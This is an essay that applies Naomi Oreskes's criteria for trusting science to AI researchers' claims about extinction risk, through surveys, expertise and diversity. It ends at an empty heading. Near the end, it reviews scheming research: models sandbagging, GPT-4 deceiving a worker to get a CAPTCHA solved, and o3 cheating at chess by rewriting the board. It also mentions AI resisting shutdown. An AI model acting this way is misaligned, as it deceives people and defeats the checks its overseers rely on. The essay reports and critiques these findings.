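# Naomi Oreskes's Why Trust Science? and the credibility of AI researchers' claims about capabilities and risk

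## What Oreskes argues, and the cases behind it

Naomi Oreskes is a historian of science at Harvard University who began her career as a geologist. Many readers know her from *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which she and Erik Conway traced how a small group of scientists, allied with industry, spread doubt about the harms of tobacco smoke and about climate change. In November 2016 she gave two Tanner Lectures on Human Values at Princeton University, which she expanded into *Why Trust Science?* (2019), a book that also contains commentaries by other scholars and her replies. The title repeats a question a man asked at one of her public lectures. She recalls in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Not Cool Ep 26* that she had just explained the history of climate science when he stood up and asked why anyone should trust the science, and she decided it was a fair question.

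Oreskes takes her examples from medicine, biology and earth science, not AI. But the claims AI researchers now make about what their systems can do and whether AI could cause human extinction raise the same question of trust, and few outsiders can check them. Oreskes argues that outsiders can instead judge a claim by looking at the community that makes it.

### The argument

The usual answer to the man's question is that scientists follow the scientific method, in which they form a hypothesis, work out what it predicts and test the prediction. Oreskes (2019) rejects this answer in *Science Isn’t Always Perfect—But We Should Still Trust It*, an article for Time. Historians have found scientists using many different methods, and the textbook method does not deliver proof. A false theory can yield a true prediction, so a successful experiment does not establish the theory behind it. A failed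 experiment does not refute the theory either, since the instrument or the design may be at fault. In *Why Trust Science?*, an interview with Rosenberg for Salon, Oreskes illustrated this second problem with the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Duhem held that if a test seemed to show that energy is not conserved, a physicist would first suspect something other than the conservation of energy, because that principle works so well elsewhere. Scientists therefore have to use judgment to decide which part is wrong.

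The philosopher Karl Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their own theories, but Oreskes observes that most of them try to prove their theories right. They also bring values and preferences to their judgments, and she thinks nobody can shed these. In her account, the microbiologist Ludwik Fleck and the historian Thomas Kuhn made progress on this problem by studying scientists as communities. Some of their successors suggested that scientific knowledge is merely what a community happens to agree on and deserves no special trust. Oreskes accepts that science is social but resists this conclusion because it leaves the success of science unexplained.

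Her own answer rests on scientists' expertise and on the checking of their claims. In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, an extract from the book, Oreskes points to scientists' "sustained engagement with the world" and the social character of their work. People trust a plumber to do plumbing because the plumber has training and a track record. Scientists deserve the same kind of trust on questions about the natural and social world because they study it for a living and have a good record of explanation, prediction and useful invention. But people don't hire a plumber as a nurse, and scientists should likewise hold back on subjects outside their own field. Customers also check a plumber's references, and Oreskes would check scientists' records too. A history of exaggeration counts against a new claim, and money from an interested party calls for closer scrutiny.

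But experts make mistakes, so other experts have to vet their claims. Scientists first try out a finding on colleagues and students, then at workshops and conferences, and may then collect more data or drop the idea. A journal editor then sends the paper to reviewers who are not the author's friends and whose job is to find fault. After publication, other researchers try to build on the result, and journals correct or retract papers in which serious errors come to light. This can take decades, so Oreskes advises scepticism towards brand-new claims. If the relevant experts still agree at the end, they have reached what she calls a consensus. Kuykendall (2022), in *Review of Naomi Oreskes’s why trust science?*, explains that the account relies so heavily on consensus because nobody has an independent measure of what scientific knowledge is, and expert agreement has to substitute for one.

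Oreskes draws on feminist philosophy of science to explain why a group of biased people should be more objective than its members. Helen Longino argues that communities achieve objectivity through criticism, which she calls "transformative interrogation". A researcher cannot see her own blind spots, but a colleague with a different background may. Diversity, meaning variety in members' backgrounds, values, methods and training, therefore helps a community find them. Men could in theory have noticed what male scientists were missing, but Oreskes says in a 2020 interview (Needham and Oreskes, *Naomi Oreskes*) that in practice it was generally women who did. She therefore defends diversity as a means to better knowledge as well as a matter of fairness.

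Oreskes takes from Sandra Harding the idea that objectivity comes in degrees. Her central claim, which Ed Gibney quotes in his review for The Philosopher, is that objectivity is likely to be greatest where critics have established channels such as peer review, where the community is open and responds to criticism without defensiveness, and where its members differ enough for a broad range of views to be heard. Ossar (2022), in *Book Review*, reads her as saying that the further a community falls short of this ideal, the less trust its consensus deserves. An outsider who cannot follow the science can still ask how far short the community falls, although the philosopher Marc Lange, one of the commentators in the book, objects that only an expert can recognise another expert.

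### Five cases of science gone awry

People who distrust climate scientists or vaccine researchers often point out that scientists have been wrong before. Oreskes examines five of their examples and argues that in each, an observer could have seen a warning sign at the time.

The oldest case is the limited energy theory. In 1873 Edward Clarke, a former professor at Harvard Medical School, published *Sex in education*, which argued against giving girls the same education as boys. He assumed that the body has a limited amount of energy, so whatever one organ uses is unavailable to the others. He wrote, "The system never does two things well at the same time." His examples were that nobody can compose a poem and saw wood at the same moment without dividing his force, and that digesting a dinner slows the brain. He concluded that a girl who studied hard during puberty would deprive her reproductive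 organs of the energy they needed, and might become ill or sterile.

Clarke reasoned from a general principle to a prediction, much as the textbook method recommends, but he didn't test the prediction. His evidence was seven women whose health had failed after hard study, picked because they had fallen ill. To show that study was the cause, he would also have needed figures for the students who stayed well and for the women who fell ill without studying.

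Doctors still liked the theory. A notice also titled *Sex in Education*, published in a medical journal in 1874, described Clarke's arguments as "supported by sound medical judgment" and suggested that his critics were defending "some pet institution". In Scotland, the psychiatrist Thomas Clouston, whose textbook Edinburgh's medical students used, taught much the same theory. Ford, Campbell and Marwick report in *The medicalisation of menstruation* (2025) that he conceded his argument was "not founded on any basis of collated statistical facts".

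Mary Putnam Jacobi, a physician and professor in New York, gathered written statements from 268 women about their schooling, exercise, work and health for *The Question of Rest for Women during Menstruation* (1877), according to a review from the time. Ninety-four of them, or 35 per cent, had never felt pain, discomfort or weakness during menstruation. Women who had exercised more at school and had a more thorough education tended to be free from suffering, the opposite of what Clarke's theory implied. Jacobi also took daily measurements of pulse, temperature and muscular strength, and she concluded that well-nourished women did not need rest. Self-reports cannot establish causation, but this was far better evidence than seven case histories, and Harvard awarded her a prize for the essay. Clarke's book had appeared in 1873, three years before Jacobi's figures. The warning signs visible then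 were his tiny sample and the objections of women, whom the medical profession largely excluded.

American geologists made the opposite mistake with continental drift, rejecting the true idea that the continents have moved across the earth's surface. The German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed drift in the 1910s, and most geologists in the United States dismissed it until the 1960s, while a number of their colleagues abroad took it seriously. Both groups had the same rocks to study, so the split probably came from differences between the geologists. Oreskes, who had already written a book about the episode, finds in all her cases some tendency to treat one method as the only proper one. Here, the Americans' ideas about method helped them discount evidence that others found impressive.

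Eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, won over many scientists and politicians in the early twentieth century. The novelist Michael Crichton argued that since scientists had agreed on eugenics and were wrong, their agreement on climate change deserves no trust either. Oreskes answers that they had not agreed. Among the critics, Ossar's review lists the anthropologists Franz Boas and Margaret Mead and the geneticists J. B. S. Haldane and Herman Muller. Muller, a socialist, saw that nobody could attribute the supposed differences between people to their genes while social conditions were so unequal. His objection was about evidence, even if his politics helped him notice the problem, and it supports Oreskes's view that values sometimes improve science.

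With hormonal birth control, the warning sign was women telling their doctors that they had become depressed on the pill. Doctors set these reports aside, and researchers discounted them because they were not "hard data". In *Defending science in a post-fact era* (Radsken, 2019), a Harvard Gazette interview, Oreskes says that she became depressed on the pill herself and recovered almost immediately after stopping. One recovery proves little, and she does not equate self-reports with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. But she argues that doctors who give such reports no weight can miss a real effect for years.

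The dental floss case concerns journalists more than scientists. News reports claimed there was little solid evidence for flossing because good trials were missing. Oreskes points out that nobody can run a double-blind trial of flossing, in which neither patients nor researchers know who is getting the treatment, because people notice whether they are flossing. Dentists do see healthier gums in patients who floss, but this evidence is weaker than she makes it sound, since people who floss probably also brush more carefully. Still, the journalists took the lack of good trials to mean that flossing had no benefit, and a reader could have caught that mistake without knowing any dentistry.

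### The criteria

Oreskes draws five themes from these cases in the book's second chapter. She also names five in the Gazette interview, but the lists differ.

| Criterion | What it requires | Where Oreskes lists it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The relevant experts agree after scrutiny, and no body of informed critics dissents | Both |
| Method | Researchers do not throw out useful evidence by insisting on one favoured technique | Both |
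| Evidence | The data can bear the conclusion, and nobody has ignored data already available | Both |
| Values | Scientists admit to their values, and colleagues can say where these distort the work | Both |
| Humility | Scientists remember that earlier claims failed and that theirs may need revision | Second chapter only |
| Diversity | Members differ enough to notice each other's blind spots | Gazette interview only |

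The interview thus lists diversity in place of humility, which the chapter lists. This does not alter the argument, since the first chapter already makes diversity a condition of any consensus worth trusting. But it makes the list easier to use, because an outsider can find out who belongs to a field and where they trained, while humility is hard to observe and easy to fake. Oreskes gives no weights or thresholds for the criteria, and she told the Future of Life Institute that they "fall out at the end of the book" from the more basic argument about expertise and vetting. She adds a version of Pascal's wager for cases where doubt remains, comparing the harm of accepting a false claim with the harm of rejecting a true one.

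### Can the account be wrong?

In the same podcast Oreskes said that "in every one of those cases" there had been no consensus. A critic can answer that this makes her account impossible to refute, because whenever scientists turn out to have been wrong, a historian can find people who disagreed and say the consensus never existed. Most scientific claims have had opponents, so the search will nearly always succeed. Oreskes also seems to apply two standards. She treats the critics of eugenics as enough to show that there was no consensus on it, yet she tells readers not to worry much about a single famous dissenter today, for instance on climate change, where her own 2004 survey of research papers found no disagreement.

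In her Australian review, *Diane Stubbings reviews Why Trust Science? by Naomi Oreskes*, Stubbings calls this defence of past errors "at best ineffective and at worst a salve for doubters". She notes how much politics the cases involve. Anti-European ideals strengthened American resistance to continental drift, and left-wing scientists opposed eugenics partly because they expected the authorities to apply it unequally across classes. If politics can influence both a mistake and its correction, a doubter may see no reason to expect the scientific community to reach the truth.

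The limited energy theory raises another difficulty, because whether a consensus supported it in the 1870s depends on whom one counts. Ford and colleagues write that a predominantly male medical profession widely endorsed the views of Clouston and his peers, and that stronger criticism came from female physicians and the public. Among the doctors who held the posts and wrote the textbooks, there was something close to a consensus. The better explanation of their error is that they were too uniform a group to test their own assumption. That explanation also comes from Oreskes, but it relies on a lack of diversity rather than a lack of consensus.

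Her best reply to the objection is a weaker claim she makes in the Time article. She writes that "typically" no consensus existed in such cases, and she grants that scientists have sometimes, though rarely, overturned truly settled science. Historians could test this claim about frequency by listing the conclusions that open and diverse communities reached after long scrutiny and counting how many later failed. The weaker claim also explains why some dissenters deserve more weight than others. Oreskes puts the odds that a lone dissenter is right close to zero only where the community has had a full chance to vet what the dissenter says. Muller and Jacobi, who had relevant expertise and raised specific objections to the evidence, were in a different position from a contrarian whose objections colleagues have already examined and rejected.

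Five cases cannot show how often a consensus fails, though, especially when one of them is a newspaper story, and other cases are harder to reconcile with the argument for trusting consensus. Nineteenth-century physicists agreed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, and they held to this view through decades of experiment. Hibbins, in *Why we should trust scientific consensus*, counts the ether among the standard counterexamples and tries to save the argument by distinguishing active from passive consensus. An active consensus, which deserves trust, forms when experts endorse a claim after rigorous scrutiny. A passive consensus is a shared assumption that nobody has properly tested. The distinction accounts well for the old belief that maggots arise spontaneously from dead flesh, but less well for the ether, which physicists did test.

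Hibbins admits that lay people will struggle to tell active from passive consensus, and Ossar doubts that non-experts could have found Oreskes's warning signs in time. Both worries apply to unresolved disputes, where her account helps only if people apply it before they know who was right. To do that, they have to find out who disagrees, whether the objections concern evidence, and whether the majority has answered those objections.

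## Consensus: what AI researchers agree on about extinction

Expert agreement can stand in for knowledge, as Oreskes's account requires, because it is hard to reach. Slater and Scholfield explain in *Trust of Science as a Public Collective Good* (2022) that scientists compete with one another and their profession rewards doubt, which makes a consensus among them meaningful.

### Counting papers and counting opinions

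In 2004, when the press was widely reporting a controversy among climate scientists, Oreskes set out to measure how far they agreed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, had concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. The US National Academy of Sciences and several scientific societies agreed. But a committee can play down dissent, so Oreskes checked these conclusions against the research itself. She collected 928 abstracts of papers published in refereed journals between 1993 and 2003 and listed in a database under "climate change". She then sorted them by the position they took. Three quarters stated or assumed that people were warming the planet, the other quarter dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position, and none disagreed.

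Some of that acceptance is indirect. Someone writing a paper on how warming will affect harvests assumes the cause of the warming, and the reviewers mostly check the part about harvests. Still, researchers who build on a claim risk their own work if it is wrong, and Oreskes thinks this is one of the ways a community vets its results. Slater and Scholfield point out that in 2019 Oreskes advised readers to be sceptical of any single paper, yet many people learned of the climate consensus from her single paper of 2004. Members of the public rarely inspect a consensus for themselves, so they have to trust someone else's report of it. In this case, other researchers repeated her study and confirmed the finding.

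Oreskes has not counted papers on AI and extinction, and her method would work poorly for this question. A paper on faster image recognition, for example, implies no position on extinction. Climate scientists were also explaining warming they had already measured, whereas extinction caused by AI would be a future event without precedent. Most of the evidence on what AI researchers think therefore comes from opinion polls. Polls measure a weaker form of agreement than the literature does, because respondents can answer in seconds without giving reasons, and their answers are not peer reviewed.

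### Three surveys and three answers

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, reports a survey of people who had written AI-related papers on a preprint server. The third poll covers people who attended a 2026 summit for leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future).

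| Survey | Who answered | When | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 got this question | October 2023 | 15% | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers, of whom 3,718 answered this question | June–July 2024 | 7.6% started, 4.3% analysed | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
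| Summit poll | 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers | February 2026 | Not reported | Probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

The three results in this table do not contradict each other, though a newspaper could use them to report either that AI experts are terrified of extinction or that they hardly think about it. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and is sure that criminals are already using AI for fraud would give AI Impacts its median answer. She might well tell the London team that fraud worries her most, even if she also finds a 5 per cent chance of extinction alarming.

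The 3.4 per cent also looks less like a dismissal of existential risk when compared with the other answers to the same question. Even the most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6 per cent of answers, followed by misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent). The team counted "alignment and control", the problem of keeping AI in line with human values and under human control, as a separate topic (4.0 per cent), and "disempowerment" as another (1.0 per cent). Together with existential risk, these make up at most 8.4 per cent of answers, or less if some answers fell under more than one topic. Most respondents would still be worried about something else, and only 9 per cent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits overall.

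The summit poll differs from the AI Impacts survey mainly in who answered. People go to a summit on existential risk because they already take the subject seriously, and the organisers warned that this skews the figures. Their question also did not mention AI, so answers could include nuclear war or any other cause. Even in this group, estimates ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Before a public event on AI existential risk, a Harvard audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' 16.2 per cent. The study attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and also to changes in the question and more than two years of AI progress.

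In the AI Impacts survey, the mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. The wording also affected the answers. AI Impacts gave other respondents, chosen at random, one of two variants of the question. One set a limit of 100 years, and the median was again 5 per cent and the mean 14.4. The other asked about extinction or disempowerment because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median rose to 10 per cent and the mean to 19.4. The increase cannot be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. The figures are too rough to support an argument that depends on the difference between 5 and 10 per cent.

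Both large surveys also predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, so they can't show what researchers have thought since. The London survey came out in March 2026, but its respondents answered in the summer of 2024. AI Impacts ran its own survey again that year, and as of June 2026 its methods *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon.

A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used the more demanding Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their estimates after seeing the group's responses. This is a little closer to the scrutiny Oreskes has in mind. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged that, if nothing changes, 18 of 24 AI risks each have more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or losses of 100 billion dollars, so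 the result provides little evidence about extinction.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that survey respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

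Dietterich is right that the survey contains this assumption, but it does not explain the headline figures, because the three extinction questions do not include it. It appears in a separate question, which asked respondents to suppose that such machines exist and to divide 100 per cent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5 per cent, and the mean was 9 per cent, lower than the mean for any of the extinction questions. The question formats differ, so the comparison is loose, but it does not suggest that the assumption raised the numbers.

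AI Impacts mainly addresses a related suspicion, that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because it asked about extinction. The group also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part to warn about AI, and their median was also 5 per cent.

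That is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result. It does not show what the 85 per cent who never replied would have said, though the London survey, which offered no payment and got replies from a smaller share of those it invited, is weaker on this point. O'Donovan and colleagues object instead to AI Impacts asking for probabilities. They argue that this treats researchers as people with special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They asked an open question, but the answers cannot be converted into a level of risk.

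AI Impacts largely concedes Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis. In its FAQ, it calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and treats the figures as rough estimates. It also says nobody knows how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction, because the question included permanent disempowerment and some respondents wrote about outcomes other than everyone dying. A headline giving a 5 per cent chance that AI "wipes out humanity" therefore claims more than the survey found. AI Impacts makes a narrower case for the survey, which is that it disproves the old claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. The evidence supports this, whatever one thinks of extinction probabilities in general. It does not show a consensus in Oreskes's sense, since the respondents' estimates are far apart and nobody has tested the reasons behind them.

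### Who counts as an expert?

Marc Lange's objection that only experts can recognise experts bears on the choice of respondents in all these surveys. Asking experts to identify each other is circular, since anyone who doubts the whole group will doubt its members' opinions of one another. In Kuykendall's summary, Oreskes replies that outsiders can use markers such as credentials, and can notice when something is amiss. For instance, most influential people who deny climate change are not climate scientists.

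Her reply works for climate because credentials separate the two sides, which they do not do for AI. The examples of extreme views in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) are the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, who puts it near zero. An outsider cannot decide which of them to believe by looking for a degree in computer science, and there is no established qualification in predicting human extinction.

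The dispute is partly between machine-learning researchers, who build and study AI systems, and AI safety researchers, who study how such systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Some people do both. Safety researchers can say that most of their machine-learning colleagues have never looked closely at the arguments about extinction. Machine-learning researchers can answer that safety researchers speculate about future systems without knowing enough about present ones.

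Field tested both complaints by asking 111 people, about a tenth of those he had emailed, how well they knew various ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that an AI system with almost any goal would pursue certain sub-goals, such as keeping itself running, because they help achieve it. The theory is central to many arguments that AI could escape human control, yet 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field writes in his abstract that 21 per cent "had heard of" it, but in his results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) The safety researchers, for their part, knew somewhat less about technical machine-learning topics such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model.

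Field suggests that some researchers dismiss the risk because they do not know the safety literature. In his data, people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field's own experiment gives his explanation little support. He had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their views hardly changed. A few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind, but one would expect a clearer effect if ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle.

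The sample is also too small to settle much. Only about ten of the 111 were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study. The safety researchers strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while the academics and industry researchers were on average close to neutral. This difference could arise because safety researchers understand the danger better, or because people who fear catastrophe are more likely to become safety researchers.

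Oreskes's point that a plumber should not work as a nurse suggests asking who is expert in each part of the extinction question. "Could AI cause human extinction?" contains several questions, and no group is expert in all of them. Machine-learning researchers are best placed to say how training shapes a system's behaviour. Safety researchers have spent more time on whether a capable system would resist control. People who study institutions are better placed to judge whether governments and companies would notice a dangerous system and stop it, but few of them publish at machine-learning conferences. Grace and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem, writing that their survey respondents are experts in AI research, with no known skill in forecasting. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey also left out the main conferences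 on AI and ethics.

Lange suggests that people who disagree about a whole body of theory usually still accept some findings in common, and can argue from those. A sceptic and a safety researcher who will never defer to each other on extinction might both accept the result of an experiment on whether a model resists being switched off. A result they both accepted would give an outsider better evidence than either side's credentials.

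### Attempts to state agreement formally

Researchers agree more about what to do than about how likely extinction is. In the AI Impacts survey, 70 per cent wanted society to give safety research higher priority. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Researchers can give either answer without thinking catastrophe is likely, and their agreement does not extend to policy. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, 35 per cent chose slower than the present, 38 per cent chose faster and 27 per cent chose no change.

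Oreskes could start her climate study from the IPCC's reports. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published its second edition in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and a panel of advisers nominated by over thirty countries and international organisations commented on the drafts. The contributors agree that current systems lack the abilities they would need to escape human control permanently, and that some of those abilities are improving. The report records disagreement about how likely such an escape is, so it is good evidence against any claim that experts have settled the question in either direction.

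In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a broader body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty members serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. These rules protect the panel from domination by one country or company, but they don't settle which disciplines count as relevant. The panel is to summarise existing research each year, without recommending policies. On extinction, it therefore depends on a literature that contains few tests of the claim.

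Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) that summaries of evidence are not enough. Bommasani thinks nobody is responsible for working out what AI researchers agree on, and that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, should do it, starting with pilot projects that borrow from the IPCC. NeurIPS has the authority to get researchers to take part, and a process in which they had to answer each other's objections would produce better evidence than another poll. But running the process at NeurIPS would also favour one side in the dispute over expertise, because most people who publish there are machine-learning researchers. That is an advantage on the technical questions, but the conference would have to bring in people from other fields before its agreement on extinction could count as that of the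 relevant experts.

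## Diversity and independence: who AI researchers are and who pays them

Oreskes argues that a community catches its mistakes better when it brings in people from other fields, because nobody questions an assumption that everyone shares. The US National Academy of Sciences already looks for a range of viewpoints when it appoints review panels, a practice scholars have called the "balancing of bias", and the IPCC seeks authors from different countries and of different races and genders. Oreskes grants that the motives for these practices may be partly political, but she thinks many scientists now see that diversity also improves knowledge.

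Critics can correct errors only if people listen to them, and many doctors did not listen when women reported becoming depressed on the pill. Widder's 75 interviews for *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) showed a similar pattern in AI, where complaints that came with numbers carried more weight than complaints from lived experience. The experts who took part in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) likewise thought the field undervalues research with human participants, which they saw as a source of useful evidence on AI safety and ethics.

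The members of a community can differ in background (gender, nationality, training), in ideas (what they assume and which methods they trust) and in funding. These differences often go together, but not always. A team from ten countries may depend on one donor and share one theory. Which difference matters most depends on the claim. Clarke's theory was about women's bodies, so women had evidence that his male colleagues lacked. No group has comparable experience of human extinction, so training, assumptions and funding probably matter more than gender in judging that risk.

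### The make-up of the field

Women are a minority of AI researchers everywhere. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, finds no meaningful progress on the gender gap in any country since 2010. Even countries with relatively high shares of women, such as Saudi Arabia (32.3 per cent), Australia (30.1) and Canada (29.6), are far from parity. New recruits will not close the gap soon. According to LinkedIn figures collected by WomenTech Network, women made up 26 per cent of new hires into American AI jobs in 2025, compared with half of hires into other jobs, though many of the AI jobs are not in research.

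The field is more varied by country. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 authors under China, 9,058 under the United States and 1,120 under South Korea, which ranks third. China now has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*. But the best-known figures in the public dispute over whether AI could cause human extinction, such as Bengio, LeCun and Yampolskiy, made their careers in North America and Europe, so that dispute is less international than the field. A narrow community can also overlook whole categories of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes AI research as dominated by White and Asian, English-speaking men, and cites researchers who argue that the community tends to neglect the problems AI causes in India and other non-Western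 countries.

Many of the people who publish AI research are still at universities. Of the eight institutions with the most authors at NeurIPS 2025, seven were Chinese universities or academies and the only company was Google. But companies build the most important systems. Of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, 87 came from industry and one from academia. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42 of them. Most people with inside knowledge of the leading systems therefore work for companies that sell them.

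### Are AI safety researchers too much alike?

Researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, often accuse AI safety researchers of being too alike to see their own blind spots. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) summarises the charge that safety researchers are mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds who mistake their own priorities for those of humanity. Data on members of LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers publish and argue, fit part of this description. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, 56.5 per cent of members work in computing, 67.1 per cent are atheists and 63.9 per cent accept consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. However, many members do not work on AI safety, so the figures describe the community around the field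 more accurately than the researchers in it.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) is an ethnography, a study of how a group works and what its members believe. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several colleagues began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to AI safety. They examined online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that these activities had joined several overlapping movements into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The movements include effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

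Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and takes a job at an AI company. The student might hear from a book, a career adviser and a forecast that AI threatens humanity, and count these as three independent sources even though they all come from the same network. In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that the people drawn to the community had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics or philosophy. That is a narrow range of training for judging whether AI threatens humanity, which depends partly on how governments and companies would behave.

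An ethnography can show how a belief spreads, but not whether it is false. Ahmed and colleagues also did not study other communities, so they cannot show that safety researchers are more alike than, say, AI ethics researchers. The paper's peer review is also open to criticism. It appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, and the editors told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the issue's authors had reviewed one another's work. They said that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative about the community or too quick to generalise about people. The editors saw this as pressure to go easy on colleagues, but generalising too quickly is also an ordinary scholarly fault, and reviewers who shared the authors' outlook were less likely to catch it. Safety researchers gave the paper little more scrutiny, at least on LessWrong, where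 someone posted the abstract and none of the three comments addressed the argument.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looked for the effects of closeness in the research itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) critically reviews studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, and compares these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

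The ape researchers reported some startling moments, such as when Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But they had often raised the animals like children, and they did not ask how many apt combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his findings.

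Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on AI scheming, including heavy use of anecdotes, missing control conditions and unclear theory. In one study of "sandbagging", or doing badly on a test on purpose, researchers told models to give wrong answers to some questions, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it could equally show that models follow instructions. In another example, GPT-4 posed as a blind person so that a hired worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat this story rarely mention that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing.

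Summerfield and colleagues suspect that the make-up of the field contributes to these faults. A small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers, and they come from what Summerfield and colleagues call a "tight-knit community" that expects very powerful AI soon, which creates a risk of groupthink. The review does not measure this effect. One test would be to give the same transcripts to people inside and outside the community and see whether the insiders find more scheming. Summerfield and colleagues do accept some of the results, such as the finding that OpenAI's o3 model often cheated at chess, trying to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games. Their review covers work only up to mid-2025.

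A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique in an online reply, and agreed that anyone claiming to know how often models misbehave needs control conditions. The researcher defended single examples in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model fail, because one failure refutes the claim that a model always follows its rules. The two sides disagreed most about language. Summerfield and colleagues object to words such as "pretending" because a model can play many roles and has no identity of its own. The researcher answered that a role can have beliefs and goals, and that users mostly deal with one role, the default assistant. By Oreskes's criteria, this exchange counts in the field's favour, because a member conceded some points and argued about others without dismissing the critics.

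It also suggests that useful criticism can come from people with the same background. Terrace began as an enthusiast who hoped that Nim would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees, and he changed his mind after adopting a stricter method. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better research because they take the risks seriously. Safety researchers also disagree among themselves. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the belief that a takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat.

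### Are the sceptics any different?

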